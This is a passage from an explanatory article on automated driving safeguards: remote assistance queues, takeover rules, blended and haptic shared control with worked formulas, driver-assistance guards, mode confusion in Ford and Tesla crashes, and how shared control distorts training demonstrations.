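Remote assistance also depends on cars needing help at different times. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. If each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, an average of 50 agents are busy and few cars wait long. If every car starts asking three times an hour, the agents can't keep up. After five minutes, more than 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait almost five minutes for an answer.

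Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests to an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked streets while they waited. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

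More agents would have shortened the queue, but a company can't keep enough people on duty for every rare emergency. Waymo instead announced a software update that would give its cars information about power cuts, so they could cross such junctions more decisively.

### Who is left to take over

Driver monitoring is the only one of these safeguards that can help with a silent failure at speed, because it is meant to keep a person watching before anything goes wrong. A camera and a firm penalty may make a sober, practised driver look at the road again, but they can't make a drunk driver sober or give a driver practice at handling emergencies after years of letting the car drive. Remote agents are competent, but the delay limits them to problems that can wait.

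The other safeguards rely mostly on the automated policy. A Level 3 car must drive safely for at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover, and then find a good place to stop if no one takes over. In June 2026, UN delegates adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while such a system is driving. That is fair to the user, but it requires a policy that can handle its own failures.

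It also requires the car to detect its own failures, because the software must identify a problem before it can request a takeover, stop the car automatically or call a remote agent. Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg several seconds before it determined that it was about to hit her. A rule requiring ten seconds' warning for the driver would not have helped, because the software had not detected the need for a warning.

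## When person and machine act on the controls together

A takeover gives the whole car at once to someone who may have been reading a moment earlier. With blended control, the automation can go on steering and braking while the driver gets back into the task. It can also assist a person who is driving all the time. The simplest version adds the two inputs in fixed proportions:

u = a × u_h + (1 − a) × u_m

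The car carries out the command u, a weighted average of the human's input u_h and the machine's input u_m. The weight a on the human's input is 1 if the person drives alone and 0 if the machine does. With a at 0.5, a driver steering 10 degrees left and a machine steering 4 degrees left make the car steer 7 degrees left.

### Taking over half the car

Zhou, Chai and colleagues, in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested this formula on 32 drivers in a simulator. After a takeover request, each driver got either full control or half of it, with *a* fixed at 0.5. The machine's half came from a recording of an experienced driver. The vehicle ahead braked at 9.8 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can. It braked at the moment of the request in the urgent version and one second later in the other.

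The researchers measured how close each driver came to a collision, in seconds. Blending increased the average margin in both versions. In the urgent version, 26 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds, five did about equally well either way, and one lost more than 0.2 seconds. But drivers tended to brake later with blending, and the time they spent dangerously close to the vehicle ahead did not fall significantly.

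Several drivers crashed in the urgent version with blending. Since only one driver did clearly worse with it, most of the others who crashed had probably come close to crashing without it too. The researchers attribute the poor results to mental overload, but their evidence is the high workload that one driver reported. The formula suggests another explanation, because with equal weights a driver who brakes fully gets only half the braking unless the machine also brakes, and the driver can't feel this through an ordinary pedal.

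### A steering wheel that pushes back

In a system like this, drivers learn what the machine is doing only from how the car moves. Haptic shared control also lets them feel a motor pushing on the steering wheel, as in the blended system that George and colleagues built. David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer, who developed the idea for cars, argued in 2012 that it lets authority shift smoothly between driver and machine without anyone pressing a switch.

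A rough model shows how. Treat each party as a spring attached to the wheel. The driver's arms pull it towards an angle θ_h with stiffness k_h, and the motor pulls it towards θ_m with stiffness k_m. The wheel settles at the angle θ where the two pulls balance:

k_h(θ_h − θ) = k_m(θ − θ_m)

Solving for θ gives the blending formula again, with a = k_h/(k_h + k_m). The driver now sets the weight a by tensing or relaxing their arms. If their arms are as stiff as the motor, a is 0.5, and if they are four times as stiff, a is 0.8. The model leaves out the pull of the tyres, which also turns the steering wheel.

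Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested haptic steering on bends in a simulator in 2012, with 42 people of varying age and experience. With haptic steering, people reversed the wheel's direction 16% less often than in manual driving, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller. The automation alone reduced that deviation by 35%, so sharing control was less precise than full automation, but it kept the driver steering instead of only supervising.

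However, drivers may come to rely on the push. In 2015 Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter had 32 people drive with several kinds of haptic guidance and switched it off without warning near the end of each drive. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the middle of the lane, and drivers liked it more than guidance that acted only when the car was over half a metre off course. But drivers steered differently for a short while after the continuous guidance stopped, which did not happen with the intermittent kind. Designers who expect the guidance to fail occasionally therefore have a reason to choose intermittent guidance.

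### How two safe plans can make a crash

Suppose an obstacle on a wide road blocks 2 metres on either side of the centre line, with the car's own width already included. The person steers to pass at +2.5 metres, on the right, and the machine steers to pass at −2.5 metres, on the left. Either plan would clear the obstacle by half a metre. The blended position is

2.5a − 2.5(1 − a) = 5a − 2.5

With equal weights, the car ends up at 0 metres and hits the obstacle in the middle. With a driver's weight of a = 0.7, it ends up at 1 metre and still hits the obstacle. The driver needs a weight of at least 0.9, nearly all the authority, for the car to pass safely on the side the driver chose. On a haptic wheel, the spring model implies that the driver's arms must be nine times as stiff as the motor to reach that weight. The driver would at least feel the conflict and might have time to push harder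 or give way.

Blending is much safer when every position between the two plans is also safe. If the driver wants to be 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre and the machine's plan is 10 centimetres right of it, any average of the two is safe. The haptic experiments on bends and lane keeping mostly tested situations of this kind, so their good results are weak evidence of how well blending works around obstacles that a car can pass on either side.

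Pete Trautman made a general version of this criticism in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015). He modelled the person's and the machine's intentions as probabilities over possible paths, and showed that linear blending follows from the model only if each party has a single favoured path and other paths become less likely the further they are from it. Someone approaching an obstacle may have two favoured paths with nothing acceptable between them. Trautman also proved that linear blending is in general not the best choice when a designer wants safety, efficiency and agreement between the two parties at once.

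### Planning jointly, or correcting as little as possible

His alternative is to choose one path using both sets of probabilities. In a simplified version, suppose the driver's steering suggests a 70% chance that they want to pass an obstacle on the right and a 30% chance that they want to pass it on the left. The machine's planner gives 40% to the right, 60% to the left and 0% to the middle, where the obstacle is. Multiplying the two gives 0.28 for the right, 0.18 for the left and 0 for the middle, so the car passes on the right, although the planner alone would have chosen the left.

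This requires a good estimate of what the driver wants. Schaff and Walter (2020) point out in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* that such methods usually assume a known set of goals, and that people often have to get close to a goal before a program can recognise it. For example, by the time a program recognises that a driver wants to pull into a driveway, it may be too late to give useful help.

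Their own method does not guess the goal. The machine adds a correction r to the human's action, and training looks for corrections that are as small as possible:

minimise the average size of r, while keeping the expected return above a set floor

The return includes only goals that apply whatever the driver's destination, such as avoiding collisions and staying in the lane. Without the rule that keeps corrections small, the machine could meet the minimum return by cancelling every input and leaving the car parked. In the obstacle example, the machine would correct a driver heading for +1.5 metres by half a metre, to +2.

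The smallest correction can be a poor one, though, because it takes the car right up to the edge of the obstacle. Also, if the driver is heading almost straight at the obstacle, a hand tremor from +0.1 to −0.1 metres moves the nearest safe position 4 metres, to the other side. A usable version would need a safety margin and a rule for sticking to one side. The floor also applies only to the average over many attempts, so individual attempts can still end in a crash. Schaff and Walter tested the method on a simulated spacecraft lander and quadrotor drone, not a car, with human and simulated pilots, and it greatly reduced crashes.

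Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, limit how often the machine overrides the person, whatever the size of each override. In one version it gets a budget, such as ten overrides per attempt, and after that it must accept whatever the person does. In the other, each override costs a penalty λ, which training adjusts after every step:

new λ = old λ − α(c − I)

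Here c is the permitted rate of overrides, I is 1 if the machine has just intervened and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the adjustment. With c = 0.1 and α = 0.01, an override raises the penalty by 0.009 and a step without one lowers it by 0.001. The penalty therefore stays level when the machine intervenes in one step out of ten.

Tan and colleagues tested their methods with simulated players on the same kind of lander and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where the methods outperformed an earlier one while intervening less often. A game player may well prefer an assistant that sometimes lets them fail, but in a car, a fixed budget of interventions would leave dangerous mistakes uncorrected once it ran out. Schaff and Walter's approach suits driving better because it interferes as little as possible while keeping performance above a set level.

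### Machines that guard a human driver

In these methods, the person takes the role of the student policy in EGPO, and the machine intervenes when an action looks dangerous. Automatic emergency braking is the most common safeguard of this kind on the road.

The guard acts only at the last moment, so the car's speed matters. With braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 25 metres from 45 miles per hour and about 65 metres from 72 miles per hour. If the guard detects a stopped car 40 metres ahead, it prevents the crash at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the car still hits at about 45 miles per hour. Similarly, the NTSB reasoned that if the Ford in the Philadelphia crash had kept to the work zone's 45-mile-per-hour limit, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or soften the impact.

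An automatic safeguard also has to be switched on to work. The NTSB found that Ford drivers could turn off emergency braking while using hands-free BlueCruise, and blamed the absence of federal performance standards. Ford replied, according to ArcaMax, that BlueCruise has required emergency braking since version 1.4, and that the car turns it back on at the next start. Ford also said this function was not a factor in either of the 2024 crashes.

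Toyota's research institute proposed a more capable guard, called Guardian, in 2019. It borrows an idea from fighter aircraft, whose computers turn the pilot's commands into movements the aircraft can safely make. The driver would control the car freely within an envelope of safe manoeuvres, and the software would correct the driver near its edge by steering, braking or accelerating.

Like a self-driving car, Guardian has to perceive the traffic and predict how it will move. Because the person handles ordinary driving, Guardian does not need some skills of an expert policy, such as choosing a lane for a turn two kilometres ahead. But whenever the driver makes a mistake, it must be able to rescue the car from situations that a good policy would never have entered.

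### When a guard should refuse a command

Emergency braking usually makes up for something the driver failed to do. To contradict a driver who is actively steering or accelerating is harder to justify, because the driver may have seen something the sensors missed. Let p be the probability that the command is dangerous, H the harm if the guard lets a dangerous command through, and R the harm if it refuses a command the driver needed. Refusal does less harm on average if

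p × H > (1 − p) × R, or p > R/(R + H)

Mistakes are rare, so p can be low even when the guard is accurate. Suppose one in 1,000 full presses of the accelerator is a mistake, and the guard blocks 99% of mistakes and 1% of proper presses. Out of 100,000 full presses, it blocks 99 mistakes and 999 proper presses, so only 9% of the presses it blocks are mistakes.

That can still be good enough for an accelerator. If a wrong refusal merely delays an overtake and a missed mistake does 50 times as much harm, the threshold is about 2%, and the guard should refuse. For steering and braking, a wrong refusal is often as harmful as a missed mistake, since a driver who swerves may be avoiding a child. The threshold is then 50%, and the guard should allow the driver's input. A guard should therefore limit acceleration much more readily than it blocks an evasive manoeuvre, except in cases such as a car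 stuck on a railway crossing.

Regulators have left the driver a good deal of authority, with exceptions such as the one in Regulation 157 for inputs that would cause an imminent collision. UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking in cars, allows a driver to interrupt the braking with an action that shows awareness of the danger, such as flooring the accelerator. An alert driver might do that to get out of the way of a lorry. But someone who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake will also press harder when the car fails to slow down, so a hard press is weak evidence that the driver intends to accelerate.

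### Not knowing who is driving

Shared control also depends on the driver knowing which functions are on. Human-factors researchers call mistakes about this "mode confusion". A driver may switch a system off by accident, for example by brushing the wheel. In George and colleagues' switched system, a torque of 0.2 newton metres was enough, roughly the weight of 100 grams at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. A higher threshold would prevent accidental switching, but the driver would then have to fight the motor in an emergency.

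Another source of confusion is partial cancellation, in which one input ends some functions and leaves others running. For example, turning the wheel against Tesla's Autopilot has traditionally ended the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. Suppose a driver steers around debris at 108 kilometres per hour and lets go, thinking the car will steer itself again. The car is still holding its speed, so the driver gets no hint from the speed that the automatic steering is off. If the car is pointing one degree off the direction of the lane and has 0.9 metres to spare on that side, it crosses the line in 1.7 seconds.

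The way a system responds to steering may also affect what people do in danger. The IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated cars online (Ford Authority, 2024). Drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in dangerous situations than drivers whose systems allow some manual steering. The survey recorded what people said they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. Even so, the result gives carmakers a reason to let drivers steer slightly without switching off the assistance.

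Ford had evidence of such misunderstandings before it launched BlueCruise in 2021. During its inquiry into the system, NHTSA asked Ford for information, partly to evaluate drivers' ability to respond, according to a letter from the agency. Ford's submissions included test reports from 2018 and 2019. The public copies are redacted, but The Wall Street Journal read the unredacted reports, and To Vima republished its account.

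In June 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, the hands-free system of its rival General Motors, on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. A driver is supposed to grab the wheel if the automatic steering fails and the car leaves its lane, but one in four participants believed the system would bring the car back by itself. With so few participants, the true share of similar drivers who believe this could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. The first warning to resume control was a flashing green light, and 80% of participants missed it, although they noticed later warnings.

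A year later, Ford tested its own unfinished system on Highway 101 in California. More than half of the drivers failed to press the right cruise-control button, and 60% wrongly believed the car would return to its lane if it strayed. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take the wheel, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

Ford says it improved the graphics and messages before the launch, and that its research and customer feedback since then have shown no sign of confusion. It also says nearly all participants understood the critical parts of the system after a single drive. General Motors says the 2018 results do not reflect its present system. These are fair points about prototypes and first-time users, but most buyers never have a supervised first drive followed by questions, and a driver who understood the system in a test can still forget months later which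 functions are on.

The names of the systems add to the confusion. After a man died in a Ford F-150 in Georgia in 2021, his family reported that the truck had been in "self-driving mode". Ford told NHTSA that the truck lacked what BlueCruise needs to work, but elsewhere it calls the kind of technology on that truck "hands-on" BlueCruise. The family is suing, and Ford maintains that the system performed as designed.

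In another case, a Ford engineer's husband was leaving a motorway near Toledo, Ohio, when their F-150 sped up, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The engineer told Ford that he had tried to turn BlueCruise off and could not. Ford later said the car's data showed that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds, and that the accelerator was fully pressed. If the data are right, he was driving manually and believed he was struggling against the automation.

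### A floored accelerator in Texas

A crash in Katy, Texas, raised the same question about a Tesla. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Model 3 drove down a residential street with a 30-mile-per-hour limit. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car continued straight into a house at more than 70 miles per hour, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The 44-year-old driver had minor injuries.

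A Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas house had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). A Tesla vice-president had said the same in June, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The driver had told police that he passed out while using Autopilot. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

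The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and has neither blamed the driver nor cleared the software. NHTSA has opened its own investigation. The Next Web nevertheless concludes that the NTSB blames the driver and not the software, and Fortune says the finding suggests the software was not to blame. The data show that the pedal went down, but not whether the driver meant to speed, mistook the pedal for the brake or had lost consciousness with his foot on it. The preliminary account also does not establish whether the software continued to steer after the override.

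The car accelerated when the driver pressed the pedal, whatever the reason for the press. If it had been travelling at the speed limit and gained speed at 4 metres per second squared, it would have taken about 4.5 seconds and 100 metres to reach 70 miles per hour. A guard with a map and working cameras could have detected in that time that the street was about to end. By the rule above, it should have limited the acceleration, because hardly anyone has a good reason to drive at 70 on such a street, and a driver who did would have lost little by going more slowly. The guard could have done this without determining whether the driver was awake.

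### What sharing control does to demonstrations

Confusion and conflict at the controls also affect what a student policy can learn from a person. Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger to avoid the delayed feel of steering under DAgger. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that people who notice they are losing control often make larger inputs, which the automation then counteracts. They add that frequent switching between two policies can make a vehicle unstable even if it would be stable under either one alone.

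The blending formula shows how this could ruin a dataset. Suppose a bend requires the wheels to turn 10 degrees, the machine wrongly steers straight ahead, and a is 0.5. A driver who has adapted to the system will steer 20 degrees to get 10. If the developer records the 20 degrees as the expert's action, a student that copies it will turn twice as sharply as it should when it drives alone.

Recording what the car actually did gives the right answer on this bend, because the driver has compensated for the machine. It fails when the two inputs combine into an action that neither would have taken alone. In the obstacle example, the record would show an expert aiming for the middle of the obstacle.

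The after-effects of haptic guidance are further evidence that people adapt their steering to a machine's help, at least briefly. A developer who wants to learn from customers' driving should therefore record what the automation was doing and how much authority the driver had at each moment. The developer should also give more weight to stretches in which the person drove alone long enough to return to their normal habits.
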